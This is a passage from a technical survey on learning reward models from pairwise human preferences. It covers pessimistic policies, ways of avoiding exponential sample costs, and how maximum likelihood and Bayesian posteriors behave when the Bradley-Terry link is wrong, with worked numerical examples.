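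In general, the loss of the pessimistic policy is at most a constant times f times a coverage term. The coverage term is the square root in the penalty formula, with z replaced by the average features of the best policy's responses. The data therefore need to cover only the best policy's responses. A greedy policy needs better coverage because it can fail by overrating any response.

The choice of v matters a great deal, though. Zhu and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, using the most common feature vector in the data, which in their own example is the vector of response 2. With this reference, responses 3 and 4 get the large penalties, so the pessimistic policy always chooses response 1 or 2 and loses at least 1.0. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the coverage term then grows in proportion to √n and the guarantee becomes empty. Pessimism keeps the policy close to a reference,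 which helps only if the reference is reasonably good.

Zhu and colleagues see their result as a theoretical reason for the usual penalty that keeps a language model close to its starting point. That penalty also relies on the starting model being a good reference. The paper's guarantees for the policy assume fixed features. When developers train the whole network, the bound on the estimation error contains a term that doesn't shrink with more data, and removing it remains an open problem.

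### Avoiding the exponential growth

The exponential growth comes from directly comparing responses that are far apart, and using intermediate responses can avoid it. Suppose two responses are 8 units apart under the logistic link. Comparing them directly takes about 12,000 comparisons for a standard error of 0.5. With three intermediate responses spaced 2 units apart, about 150 comparisons of each neighbouring pair, or roughly 610 in total, estimate the full gap with the same precision. With steps of this size, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the total gap. The bounds of Shah and colleagues don't account for this saving, because they use the same worst-case γ for every pair.

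The difficulty is finding suitable intermediate responses without knowing the scores. Two papers from 2025 do this while collecting data.

*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) considers a policy that writes new responses during training and receives human choices between them. Earlier guarantees for this setting required a number of comparisons that grows exponentially with R_max, the largest possible gap between two rewards, and other researchers had conjectured that this was unavoidable.

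The problem is easiest to see when the policy's responses compete with those of a weak model. Suppose one response is 10 units better than the weak model's, and the best possible response is 12 units better. Both win almost every time, and their win rates differ by only 0.00004. Against an opponent as good as the first response, their win rates would be 50% and 88%.

The SE-POPO algorithm therefore replaces the opponent at intervals. It trains a policy against the starting model, uses the result as the next opponent, and repeats this about R_max times. In each interval, it favors exploring responses that might win more often against the current opponent. Even against a weak opponent, the policy gains at least a constant amount of reward per interval, so the opponent eventually becomes good enough for a lemma to apply. Under this lemma, if a response leads its opponent by at most 1 unit, its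 shortfall from the best response is at most 20R_max times the difference between the two responses' win rates against that opponent.

The number of comparisons needed to come within ε of the best reward is then proportional to R_max⁷/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors and the number of features. The growth in R_max is no longer exponential, but the seventh power is still large. If the earlier bounds grow as e^R_max and we ignore constants, the new bound is smaller only when R_max exceeds about 21. An option whose reward is 21 higher than its opponent's loses less than once in a billion comparisons. For realistic reward ranges, the idea of replacing the opponent is probably more useful than the bound.

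Chen and colleagues also tested the idea on an 8-billion-parameter language model, with a reward model in place of human judges. They used a simplified version of SE-POPO that needs less computation. Its win rate on held-out prompts was 73.3%, only slightly above the 73.0% for an earlier exploration method and the 72.4% for repeated rounds of DPO.

A separate experiment isolates the effect of the opponent more clearly. It compared repeated DPO with both responses taken from the current policy against repeated DPO with one response taken from the starting model. After three rounds, the two policies had almost the same win rate against the starting model, a weak opponent (91.2% and 89.4%, respectively), but very different average rewards (−0.02 and −2.63). The paper's table swaps these two rewards, which contradicts its text and its main results.

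Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback*, solve a related problem, in which an algorithm searches for the best option by choosing which pairs people compare. An option's score is an unknown smooth function of its features, described by a kernel, as in the previous section's Gaussian process model. They measure regret, which here is the sum, over all T comparisons, of how far the chosen options' chances of beating the best option fall below 50%.

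The best earlier bound for common kernels was proportional to Γ(T)κ²√T, where Γ(T) measures how complicated a function the kernel allows and κ is 1/F′ at the largest score gap. For scores between −5 and 5, κ exceeds 22,000 and κ² is about 485 million. The new bound is proportional to √(Γ(T)T), apart from logarithmic factors, so κ no longer appears in the leading term. For common kernels, the new bound grows at the same rate as the best bounds for algorithms that observe noisy scores directly.

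In each round, their algorithm selects the pairs whose estimated outcome is most uncertain, then discards every option that clearly loses to another. The remaining options have increasingly similar scores, so the comparisons take place where the link is steep. For rounds after the first, the proof replaces κ with 6, which is valid if no remaining option beats another more than about 79% of the time.

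The guarantee holds only once T exceeds some threshold T₀. Since κ still affects the first round, a wider range of scores presumably requires a larger T₀, so the flat tails would still delay the point at which the guarantee applies. In simulations, including one based on ratings of 275 restaurants, the algorithm had lower regret than the method behind the earlier bound.

Both algorithms need to choose new comparisons as they learn. Developers who work with a fixed set of human choices can't do this, so their precision depends on how many close pairs the data set contains.

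### Which results need the logistic link

Shah and colleagues' theorem covers any link with a positive γ, including the normal link. Lee and Courtade's framework is broader and includes both the Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models. The other three papers assume the logistic link throughout. None of these guarantees applies directly when the analyst doesn't know the link.

Some of the arguments would carry over to other links. The failure of the greedy policy in the four-response example needs only a link under which a response that is one unit worse sometimes wins. The positive result of Zhu and colleagues requires that no answer have a pull greater than 1. This doesn't hold for the normal link, so the constants would have to change. Zhu and colleagues leave the Thurstone model to future work.

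The lemma behind SE-POPO seems to need only a link that is steep near the centre, and a version for the normal link looks feasible. However, Chen and colleagues prove their rate only for Bradley-Terry and list other preference models as an open question. The value of 6 in Kayal and colleagues' proof also comes from the slope of the logistic curve.

Even the exponential growth is specific to the logistic link. For large gaps t, the information in a comparison falls roughly as e^(−t) under the logistic link, as te^(−t²/2) under the normal and as 1/t³ under the Cauchy. But a pair with a given lopsided win probability has a much larger gap under the Cauchy link than under the other two, so the slower decline in information doesn't make the Cauchy the easiest to work with.

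## What does maximum likelihood recover when the link is wrong?

When the link is wrong, maximum likelihood estimates still converge as data accumulate, to the scores whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the true ones, averaged over the pairs that people compared. The size of the score gaps therefore depends on which pairs people compared, and more data of the same kind doesn't remove the error. The estimated order of the options is still correct if people compare all pairs equally often, but it can be wrong if they compare only some pairs.

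### The closest model in the wrong family

Suppose people choose A over B with true probability p, and the model gives this choice probability q. Each new comparison then adds p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q) to the log-likelihood on average. This can be rewritten as

If the true probability that one item is preferred to another is p and the model predicts q, the expected log-likelihood of one comparison is [p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)] − KL(p, q), where KL(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

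The bracket depends only on how people really choose, so fitting can't change it. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. With many comparisons, the average log-likelihood approaches its expected value, so the maximum likelihood estimate approaches the scores that minimise

Σ π_AB KL(p_AB, F(s_A − s_B)),

where π_AB is the share of all comparisons that involve A and B. The fitted model at these scores is the KL projection of the truth onto the model family.

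Stanford's lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) give this argument for statistical models in general. The econometrician Halbert White developed the theory in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982). He warned that when the model is wrong, the estimate may not converge to the quantity the analyst wants, and the standard significance tests are invalid.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove the result for Bradley-Terry reward models, with the same weighting by how often people compare each pair. They also tested it on simulated data. They started with choice probabilities that follow Bradley-Terry, then altered them so that no scores could reproduce them but the KL projection stayed the same. With 131,072 comparisons, the scores fitted to both versions were close to the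 same target. The average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points for the original version and 6.6 for the altered one.

### When Bradley-Terry can represent the data

The divergence can reach zero only if some scores reproduce the true probabilities. For Bradley-Terry, Pukdee and colleagues show that this requires each response y to have a positive number h(y) such that the odds of choosing y over y′ are h(y)/h(y′) for every pair in the data. This is another form of the rule that odds multiply along a chain.

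They also give a condition on how the data came about. Suppose the chosen response comes from one distribution, p₊, and the rejected response comes independently from another, p₋. The odds that y is the chosen one, when y and y′ appear together, are then

p₊(y) p₋(y′) / (p₊(y′) p₋(y)) = h(y)/h(y′), with h = p₊/p₋.

Bradley-Terry therefore fits exactly, and the score of a response is log(p₊/p₋).

For example, suppose a strong model writes answers A, B and C with probabilities 60%, 30% and 10%, a weak model writes them with probabilities 20%, 30% and 50%, and a developer always labels the strong model's answer as chosen. The values of h are then 3, 1 and 0.2. A is chosen in 75% of its pairings with B, B in 83% of its pairings with C, and A in 94% of its pairings with C, which match the Bradley-Terry probabilities for these values of h. Nobody judged the answers, so the logistic link comes entirely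 from how the developer made the pairs.

Independence between the chosen and rejected responses is sufficient for Bradley-Terry to hold, but not necessary. If one language model writes both responses and people choose between them exactly according to Bradley-Terry, the chosen and rejected responses are usually still dependent. The other half of the theorem establishes only that some data set with independent responses would have the same choice probabilities. Pukdee and colleagues suggest checking for independence as a diagnostic, and they warn about data in which someone made the chosen response by editing the rejected one. Such dependence is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't by itself show that Bradley-Terry is wrong.

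### The same people, different pairs

A small example shows how the choice of pairs affects the estimate. Suppose responses differ in one feature, such as the number of correct steps in a solution, and the score is that feature times a slope. The true slope is 1 and the true link is Cauchy. People then choose the better response 75.0% of the time when the feature gap is 1 and 89.8% of the time when it is 3.

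An analyst fits a logistic link with slope b. If half the comparisons have each gap, the likelihood equation approaches

1 × (0.750 − F(b)) + 3 × (0.898 − F(3b)) = 0,

where F is the logistic sigmoid. The solution is b ≈ 0.80, which predicts 69% and 92%. The prediction is three times as far off at the small gap as at the large one, because the equation multiplies each error by the size of the gap. Other mixtures of pairs give other slopes.

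| Share of comparisons with gap 1 | Fitted slope | Prediction at gap 1 | Prediction at gap 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.10 | 75.0% | 96.4% |
| 90% | 1.00 | 73.2% | 95.3% |
| 50% | 0.80 | 69.1% | 91.7% |
| 10% | 0.73 | 67.6% | 90.0% |
| 0% | 0.72 | 67.3% | 89.8% |
| *Truth* | | 75.0% | 89.8% |

The fitted slopes aren't directly comparable with the true slope of 1, because the two links have different units. But the fitted slope also changes with the size of the gaps, even when people's preferences stay the same. A team that collects only comparisons with small gaps will report a slope of 1.10, while a team that collects only large gaps will report 0.72. Neither team will notice a problem, because each model fits its own data perfectly. With even smaller gaps the slope would approach 1.27, and with gaps of 10 it would be 0.34.

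Predictions outside the range of the data can be worse. At a gap of 6, people choose the weaker response 5.3% of the time, but the model fitted to the even mixture predicts 0.8%.

A larger sample makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct it. After 10,000 comparisons in the even mixture, the usual formula, which assumes that the model is correct, gives the slope a standard error of 0.015. The sandwich estimate, which the Stanford notes derive for wrong models, divides the variance of the log-likelihood's derivative by the square of its average curvature, and gives 0.016. Both standard errors describe how far the estimate is likely to be from 0.80. A Bayesian posterior would narrow around the same value.

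When the link is right, the choice of pairs matters much less. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, prove that if Bradley-Terry is true, the estimates of all the scores converge to the true scores under very general designs. The limit then doesn't depend on which pairs are compared, though the speed of convergence does.

This effect is hard to separate from others with real annotators. Pukdee and colleagues trained the last layer of a reward model on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public data sets, then tested the four versions on the same pairs, labelled by another reward model. Accuracy ranged from 74.0% to 82.2%. They explain the differences by the size of the learned score gaps and by how well each data set covers the test pairs. The data sets also differ in subject matter and in how they were labelled, so we can't tell from these results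 how much of the difference, if any, comes from a wrong link.

### When the order survives

Many uses need only the order of the options. If people compare every pair equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit recovers the correct order in the limit of unlimited data, whatever the true link is. The two-step proof uses W_A, which is A's average chance of winning against all the options, counting a comparison with itself as one half.

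1. **The win rates have the same order as the true scores.** If s_A > s_C, then F(s_A − s_B) > F(s_C − s_B) for every opponent B, because F is increasing. Averaging over the opponents gives W_A > W_C. Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, make this point for every model with an increasing link.
2. **The fitted scores have the same order as the win rates.** A Bradley-Terry fit makes each option's expected wins equal its actual wins. If ŝ denotes the fitted scores, this means W_A = G(ŝ_A), where G(t) is the average of the logistic sigmoid at t − ŝ_B over all options B. G is increasing and is the same function for every option, so a higher win rate means a higher fitted score.

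*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) proves the second step and traces its main equation back to Zermelo. This version doesn't need equal numbers of comparisons, only that both responses in each pair are drawn independently from one distribution and that win rates are measured against opponents from that distribution. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves a similar result for the random-utility model. If the noise on every option is drawn independently from one distribution of almost any shape, the fitted order matches the order of average utility. The proof also allows for a ridge penalty.

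The second step relies on the logistic link, but another argument covers fits with other links. Suppose A is truly better than C, but the fitted model gives C the higher score. Swapping the two scores makes the results between A and C more probable, because A beats C more often than not. A also does better than C against every other opponent, so the swap makes those results more probable as well. The swap therefore raises the expected log-likelihood, so the original scores didn't maximize it.

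When every pair is compared equally often, maximum likelihood with the wrong link recovers the order of the items but not the gaps between their scores. Suppose the true link is Cauchy, and A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. Then A beats C 80.8% of the time. A logistic fit to equal numbers of all three comparisons ranks A, B and C correctly, but predicts 68.4% for A over B and for B over C, and 82.4% for A over C.

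The proof also requires the same link for all pairs, and this condition fails if the noise differs between options. *AnyRank* (2026) gives an example with three AI policies. The first earns a reward of 1 in 30% of attempts and 0 otherwise, the second earns 1 in 70% and 0 otherwise, and the third always earns 0.85. The third has the highest average reward, but the second beats it whenever it earns 1, which is 70% of the time. Bradley-Terry still ranks by win rate, so it puts the second policy first, and more data only increases confidence in this wrong ranking.

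### How a sparse graph can reverse the order

When people compare only some of the pairs, even two similar links can produce different rankings. Suppose people prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 70% of the time and D to C 85% of the time, and nobody compares any other pair. The ranking of A against D then depends on how far each one's estimated score is above C's.

| Link | A's lead over C | D's lead over C | Higher score |
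|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.847 + 0.847 = 1.695 | 1.735 | D |
| Normal | 0.524 + 0.524 = 1.049 | 1.036 | A |

If the normal link is true, a logistic fit will rank D above A however many comparisons people make of these three pairs. We can't detect the error from the data, because the three pairs form a chain without a loop. Any link can therefore reproduce all three percentages exactly, and the KL divergence is zero. Bradley-Terry meets Pukdee and colleagues' condition for representing the data perfectly, which covers only pairs that appear in the data.

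This reversal would do little harm, since under the normal link people would prefer A to D only 50.5% of the time. Reversals can be much larger when the true link has heavier tails than the fitted one. Suppose the true link is Cauchy, the first two figures are 90%, and people prefer D to C 97% of the time. Then they would prefer D to A 93% of the time, while the logistic fit gives A a 71% chance of beating D. Careless answers can have a similar effect. Suppose the first two figures are still 90%, but the true link is logistic with 10% random answers and people prefer D to C 94.8% of the time. Then they would prefer D to A 60% of the time, while a plain logistic fit gives A an 82% chance of beating D.

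A few direct comparisons can correct the order. In the Cauchy example, about three comparisons of A and D for every hundred of each of the other pairs are enough to put D ahead in the limit. They have this much influence because the fitted model predicts them badly, while small errors on the other pairs barely lower the likelihood. The fitted gap between A and D would still be much too small.

### When a model computes scores from features

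The proof for equal comparisons assumes that each response has its own free score. A reward model computes all its scores from shared weights, so the guarantee no longer holds. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem by Ge and colleagues about scores of the form θ·z with fixed features z. For a broad class of training objectives that includes Bradley-Terry, there are features and annotators for which the fitted model ranks one response above another even though every annotator prefers the other. The same weights are fitted to all the comparisons, and the unanimous pair may have little influence on them.

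A wrong link can also distort the weights. Suppose the true link is Cauchy and the score is the sum of two features, each with a weight of 1. In half the comparisons, the responses differ by 1 in the first feature only, and in the other half they differ by 3 in the second feature only. A logistic fit then gives the first feature a weight of 1.10 and the second a weight of 0.72, as in the table of slopes above. If one response is 1 higher than another on the first feature and 1.2 lower on the second, people would choose it 44% of the time, but the model predicts 56%.

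*Regression Analysis Under Link Violation* (Li and Duan, 1989) shows that a regression with the wrong link can still find the right direction for the weights, meaning their ratios to each other. In a preference model, the right direction puts all responses in the correct order, including those that nobody has compared, and only the overall scale of the scores is wrong.

Let x be the difference between the features of two responses, so that the true probability of choosing the first is F(θ·x). The result needs three conditions:

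- **A convex loss.** The loss, which is minus the log-likelihood, must be convex in the score gap, as it is for a fitted logistic or normal link. The true link can have any shape.
- **A proper minimum.** The expected loss must have a finite best fit.
- **Linear conditional averages.** For any weights b, the average of b·x among pairs with the same value of θ·x must be a linear function of θ·x. For comparisons with no fixed order, the average is then simply c(θ·x) for some constant c.

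The third condition holds if x has an elliptically symmetric distribution, meaning that its density is constant on ellipses around its centre, as with a multivariate normal.

The proof compares any candidate weights b with a multiple of the true weights θ. Among pairs with the same value of θ·x, the choice doesn't depend on anything else about x, and the average of b·x is c(θ·x) for some constant c. Because the loss is convex, the average loss of b over these pairs is at least as large as the loss at c(θ·x). The weights cθ therefore fit at least as well as b. This holds for every b, so the best fit is a multiple of θ, and the multiple is positive because the true link is increasing. In the example with two features, the third condition fails because each pair differs in only one of them.

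Kuchelmeister and van de Geer (2023), in *Finite sample rates for logistic regression with small noise or few samples*, study a logistic fit to data from a normal link, with normally distributed features. They prove that, in the limit of infinite data, the fit recovers the direction of the weight vector exactly but not its length, though each true length corresponds to exactly one fitted length. By their equation, a true length of 1 gives a fitted length of 1.70, and a true length of 5 gives about 9.0. The ratio of fitted to true length rises from 1.60 when the signal is very weak to 1.81 when it is very strong, so even in this case the scale depends on the mixture of score gaps in the data.

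They add that their proof extends easily to centrally symmetric features, for which x and −x are equally likely, but central symmetry alone can't be enough. Feature differences are always centrally symmetric when the two responses are in random order, including in the chain of A, B, C and D, where the fitted order was wrong. The proof uses the stronger property that the distribution is unchanged by any rotation.

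### How far real features meet the condition

Real features won't be exactly elliptical, so it matters how the error grows as they depart from it. Duan and Li (1991), in *A Bias Bound for Least Squares Linear Regression*, answer this for least squares, which amounts to fitting a linear link. They prove that the angle between the fitted and true directions satisfies

sin²(angle) ≤ ν(1 − R²) / (R²(1 − ν)),

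if the right side is below 1. R² is the share of the variance in the outcome that the regression explains. The number ν measures how far the conditional averages depart from straight lines, and is zero for elliptical features.

For two features spread evenly over a square, ν is at most 2/27, which it reaches when one feature's true weight is a third of the other's. With those weights, the angle is at most 12.5 degrees if the true link is increasing. Other weights can give larger angles even though ν is smaller. If one weight is a tenth of the other, the same construction gives about 22 degrees. With normally distributed features, directions 12.5 degrees apart would give opposite rankings for 7% of pairs, and directions 22 degrees apart for 12%. Duan and Li note that when ν is 2/27, the worst-case bias can exceed the sampling error after a dozen or so observations. The number of observations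 needed grows in proportion to the number of features minus one, so in a model with thousands of features, sampling error stays important at much larger sample sizes.

Sampling error may be the larger problem when only the last layer is trained. Sawaya, Uematsu and Imaizumi (2024), in *High-Dimensional Single-Index Models*, study normally distributed features when the number of features is comparable to the number of observations. Each estimated weight is then a multiple of the true one plus random noise of about the same size, even in large data sets. Pukdee and colleagues used a language model with 4,096 features and trained on 10,000 comparisons.

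Studies of language model activations offer some indirect evidence about the shape of the features. *Expected Attention* (2025) found that the activations it examined mostly have single-peaked, roughly normal distributions, apart from a few heavy-tailed outliers. It cites earlier work in which activations at some other points in the network looked closer to a Laplace distribution. *Steer-to-Detect* (2026) found that, in three open models, activation vectors have nearly the same length, and their directions cluster around a single average within human-written text and within machine-written text.

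These results are encouraging, but they don't establish the condition. Features can each be normal without being jointly elliptical. The condition also concerns differences between the responses that people compared, whereas these studies looked at activations from single texts. *Steer-to-Detect* averaged over several layers and many words, while a reward model's features usually come from the final layer at the end of the response.

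*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) shows that a model's raw output scores for the next word lie on the surface of a high-dimensional ellipse, because the last layer first rescales its activations to a fixed length. This doesn't establish elliptical symmetry, which depends on how the points are spread. For example, points gathered in a few tight clusters on a sphere would not be elliptically symmetric.

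How developers choose pairs also matters. Choosing pairs with similar true scores does no harm in itself, because it leaves the averages at each value of θ·x unchanged. Edited pairs are more worrying. If some differ only in tone and others only in a factual correction, the data resemble the example with two features, and a wrong link can distort the estimate of how much people value one relative to the other. Developers can check for this by plotting the averages of other combinations of the feature differences against the fitted score gap. If the plots are clearly curved, the choice of link could affect the ranking as well as the scale.

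## Does a Bayesian posterior protect against a wrong link?

A Bayesian posterior gives little protection against a wrong link. As comparisons accumulate, it concentrates around the same scores as the maximum likelihood estimate, and it narrows almost as if the link were right. Remedies that only widen the posterior leave its centre in the wrong place. A prior over several links can move the centre, but only if one of those links is close to the truth and the data are sufficient to distinguish between them.

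### Where the posterior settles

The prior stays fixed while the log-likelihood grows with every comparison, so the posterior concentrates at the KL projection, the same limit that maximum likelihood reaches. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, established this kind of limit for wrong models in general.

In the previous section's example, the true link was Cauchy, the fitted link was logistic, and half the pairs had a feature gap of 1 and half a gap of 3. The fitted slope approached 0.80, which predicts that people choose the better response 69.1% of the time at the small gap. The true rate is 75.0%, which a slope of 1.10 would give. Even if the prior favoured 1.10 over 0.80 by a million to one, about 850 comparisons would typically cancel that advantage.

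Berk also showed that the posterior may never settle when several parameter values fit equally well. This happens in the earlier Cauchy case, where A beats B 99% of the time, C really wins half its comparisons with each, and there are two peaks, one near A's score and one near B's. Changing one of C's losses into a win multiplies the odds in favour of the peak near A by about 99. As data accumulate, the posterior puts nearly all its weight on one peak, then moves to the other, and keeps switching.

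### The width of the posterior

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) prove in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* that the posterior still approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum likelihood estimate when there is a single best fit. For a model with one parameter, such as the slope, that distribution has variance 1/(nV), where n is the number of comparisons and V is the average curvature of the log-likelihood per comparison. Over repeated samples, the estimate has the sandwich variance from the previous section, Λ/(nV²), where Λ is the variance of the derivative of one comparison's log-likelihood. With several parameters, the sandwich variance is V⁻¹ΛV⁻¹/n, named for the Λ between two copies of V⁻¹.

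If the model is right, Λ equals V and the two variances agree. If the model is wrong, either variance can be larger. Kleijn and van der Vaart give the example of a normal model that assumes a standard deviation of 1. If the true standard deviation is 3, a 95% credible interval for the mean contains the true mean only 49% of the time. If the true standard deviation is 0.5, the interval contains the true mean more than 99.9% of the time.

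In the preference example, V is 0.448 and Λ is 0.511, so the slope's actual sampling variance is 14% larger than its posterior variance. A 95% credible interval therefore contains the best-fitting slope about 93% of the time, which is a minor fault.

The wrong centre is much more serious. After 10,000 comparisons, the posterior standard deviation of the predicted probability at the small gap is about 0.003. The prediction is off by 0.06, which is nearly 19 standard deviations. With 30 comparisons, the standard deviation would be about as large as the error. By about 110 comparisons, the true probability would lie at the edge of a typical 95% interval, and with more data it would fall outside.

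The width can't be far wrong here because the answers are independent and each has only two outcomes, so its variance is p(1 − p). A model that predicts p well therefore also gets the variance nearly right. Dependence between answers can cause a larger error. Suppose 100 annotators give 100 answers each, and the effects on the slope of any two answers by the same annotator have a correlation of 0.05. The sampling variance is then about six times what it would be with independent answers. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) extends the limit theorem beyond independent data and again finds that credible sets can be too narrow or too wide.

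### A simulation with over a million models

Scholz and Bürkner (2023), in *Posterior Accuracy and Calibration Under Misspecification in Bayesian Generalized Linear Models*, tested wrong links by fitting over a million Bayesian regression models with flat priors to simulated data sets of 100 observations. They varied both the link and the distribution of the outcome. For outcomes between two bounds, they used the logit, the cauchit (the inverse of the Cauchy link) and the cloglog, which is asymmetric and so could not serve as a link for comparisons. They left out the probit because its results are almost indistinguishable from the logit's. For outcomes with only a lower bound, they used the log and softplus links.

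Calibration in this study means how often a 95% credible interval for one coefficient excludes zero. The interval should exclude zero in 5% of data sets when the true coefficient is zero, and as often as possible when it isn't. For outcomes between two bounds, the choice of link made little difference, although the logit did slightly better than the others whichever link was true. Even ordinary linear regression had similar error rates. The choice mattered more for outcomes with only a lower bound, where the softplus link did clearly worse on data generated with a log link.

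The outcomes were continuous, so the results don't transfer directly to choices between two options. The results most likely to carry over are those about whether a feature affects choices at all. If a preference model has one feature and its true weight is zero, every link gives a probability of 50% for every pair. The link then can't be wrong, so the false positive rate should be right in large samples.

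The study provides much less evidence about the size of score gaps. Scholz and Bürkner compared errors in the coefficient only where the fitted link was the true one, because different links put coefficients on different scales. All the predictors were also normally distributed, the favourable case in which fitting the wrong link still gives the right direction for the weights. Finally, 100 observations are too few to show the main problem in the example above, that the posterior concentrates tightly around a wrong prediction as the data grow.

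### Widening the posterior

The table shows the results of several remedies applied to 10,000 comparisons from the example. Each row gives a typical 95% interval for the probability that people choose the better response at the small gap. The true probability is 75.0%.

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Ordinary posterior, logistic link | 68.4–69.7% |
| Sandwich variance | 68.4–69.7% |
| Tempered, each comparison counts half | 68.2–69.9% |
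| Tempered, each comparison counts 1/90 | 63.1–75.0% |
| Average over logistic and normal links | 68.4–69.7% |
| Average over logistic and Cauchy links | 74.1–75.9% |
| Logistic link with unknown lapse rate | 73.8–76.2% |

A sandwich-corrected posterior keeps the original centre but takes its variance from the sandwich formula. *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions* (Bissiri, Holmes and Walker, 2013) mentions several such proposals. Here the correction is too small to change the rounded interval. It would be more useful when the same annotators give repeated answers, if the analyst computes Λ from each annotator's total contribution.

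Tempering raises the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate, before multiplying it by the prior. With η = 0.5, each comparison counts half. The likelihood still peaks at the same slope, so tempering can only widen the posterior and pull it towards the prior. For the interval to reach 75%, η would have to be about 1/90, which would discard almost all the information in the data.

*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives the best-known case for tempering. Its example is a linear regression in which the true curve is a flat line. About half the data points lie exactly on the line and the rest have normal noise, but the model assumes equal noise everywhere. The candidate curves were polynomials of up to degree 50. With a sample of 100, the ordinary posterior fitted the noise, even though the prior gave the flat line substantial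 weight. The paper's SafeBayes method chooses η by testing the posterior on each new data point in turn. It selected about 0.4 and predicted well. This example differs from a wrong link because the model family contained the right curve and was wrong only about the noise, whereas a model with the wrong link doesn't contain the right curve.

In *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression*, de Heide, Kirichenko and colleagues (2019) extend the theory to models that include logistic regression. Their guarantee requires the model to contain the true average outcome for every value of the features. For yes-or-no choices, that average is the choice probability, so the condition amounts to having the right link. They suspect the result holds more widely, but leave this to future work.

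Their logistic simulation doesn't fill the gap, because its logistic model is correct. The simulation has 25 features that have no effect. The hidden variable that determines each answer's probability is symmetric around zero for any values of the features, so every answer is in effect a fair coin flip, which a logistic model with all weights at zero describes exactly. A tempered posterior with η = 0.125 predicts better than the ordinary one because it shrinks the weights more strongly towards their true value of zero.

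Wu and Martin (2020) test tempering under a wrong logistic link in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*. They estimate the improvement in a medical measurement at which half of patients report feeling better. In a preference model, the nearest equivalent is an exchange rate, such as how much extra accuracy makes up for a rude tone. The true response curve is a mixture of two normal curves, and four methods choose η from the data. The next table gives the percentage of nominal 95% intervals that contained the true value, as a range over the four methods.

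| Departure from the logistic link | 100 observations | 400 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 92–95% | 89–93% |
| Moderate | 84–89% | 56–65% |
| Severe | 73–75% | 23–29% |

More data made the intervals less trustworthy because they narrowed around a wrong value. In the severe case with 400 observations, the four methods gave average learning rates between 0.82 and 1.00, too close to 1 to make much difference.

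Miller and Dunson's coarsened posterior (2019) deals with the growth in confidence more directly. It requires the model to match the data only approximately, and a simple version sets η = α/(α + n). The data then never count for more than α comparisons, however large n becomes. In the preference example, α would have to be about 110. Choosing α is difficult because the right value depends on how wrong the link is.

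### Changing what the posterior estimates

Bissiri and colleagues replace the log-likelihood with any loss l(θ, x) that connects the parameter θ to the data x, and update the prior π by

π(θ | x) ∝ e^(−l(θ, x)) π(θ).

They justify this form partly by coherence, the requirement that updating on two datasets in turn give the same result as updating on both together. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood, the formula gives the ordinary posterior, which then represents beliefs about the best-fitting parameter, whether or not the model is true. This makes the ordinary posterior easier to interpret under a wrong link, but doesn't bring the best-fitting scores closer to the true ones.

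A loss that involves no link can help. In the medical example, Wu and Martin used one that counts how often the estimated threshold misclassifies a patient. They scaled it so that the intervals would have the intended coverage in resampled data. In every setting, 93% to 97% of the intervals then contained the true threshold. In the severe case with 400 observations, these intervals were nearly three times as long as the tempered ones. This scaling was essential, because only 62% of the intervals contained the true value when SafeBayes set the scale instead.

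For comparisons, a similar loss would count how often the lower-scored option wins. This could support a posterior over rankings, but it would not measure the size of the gaps. In the two-gap example, every positive slope gives the same ranking and therefore the same loss. Training a policy on the reward would still require another way to set the reward's size.

### Putting a prior on the link

Giving several links prior weight and averaging over them can move the centre of the posterior. In the example, the log-likelihood per comparison is about 0.0055 higher under the true Cauchy link than under the best logistic fit. After 1,000 comparisons, the odds in favour of the Cauchy link are roughly 250 to 1, and after 10,000 the logistic link has practically no weight.

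This works because the candidates include the Cauchy link. If they are only the logistic and normal links, 10,000 comparisons favour the logistic by roughly 100 million to one. Its posterior probability is then close to 100%, even though it is wrong, and the averaged prediction is still 69.1%. Bissiri and colleagues, citing earlier work, question what such model probabilities can mean when the analyst knows that none of the candidates is true.

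A link with an adjustable shape covers more possibilities. Albert and Chib's 1993 paper, the source of the standard sampler for the normal link, also allows a Student t link, whose tails range from Cauchy to normal. The analyst can also include an unknown lapse rate. In the example, a logistic link with 18% random answers reproduces both observed percentages exactly, so its interval in the table includes the truth. At a gap of 6, though, it predicts 90.9%, while the truth is 94.7% and the plain logistic fit gives 99.2%. Predictions outside the range of the data still depend on the analyst's choice of link family.

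A prior over links has an advantage over a single link when the data contain no information about which link is right. In the previous section's chain of A, B, C and D, the logistic and normal links ranked A and D in opposite orders, and both fitted the data perfectly. An analyst who gives the two links equal weight, with comparable priors on the scores, will get a probability of about one half that A is better than D. More comparisons of the same three pairs won't change this, whereas with a single link they would push the probability toward zero or one.

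Few papers seem to apply these remedies to pairwise preferences. The closest is perhaps *A Bayesian nonparametric approach for generalized Bradley-Terry models in random environment* (2018), which puts a flexible prior on the distribution of the players' strengths. It assumes the function that converts strengths into win probabilities is known, so it doesn't protect against a wrong link.

### When the posterior chooses the next question

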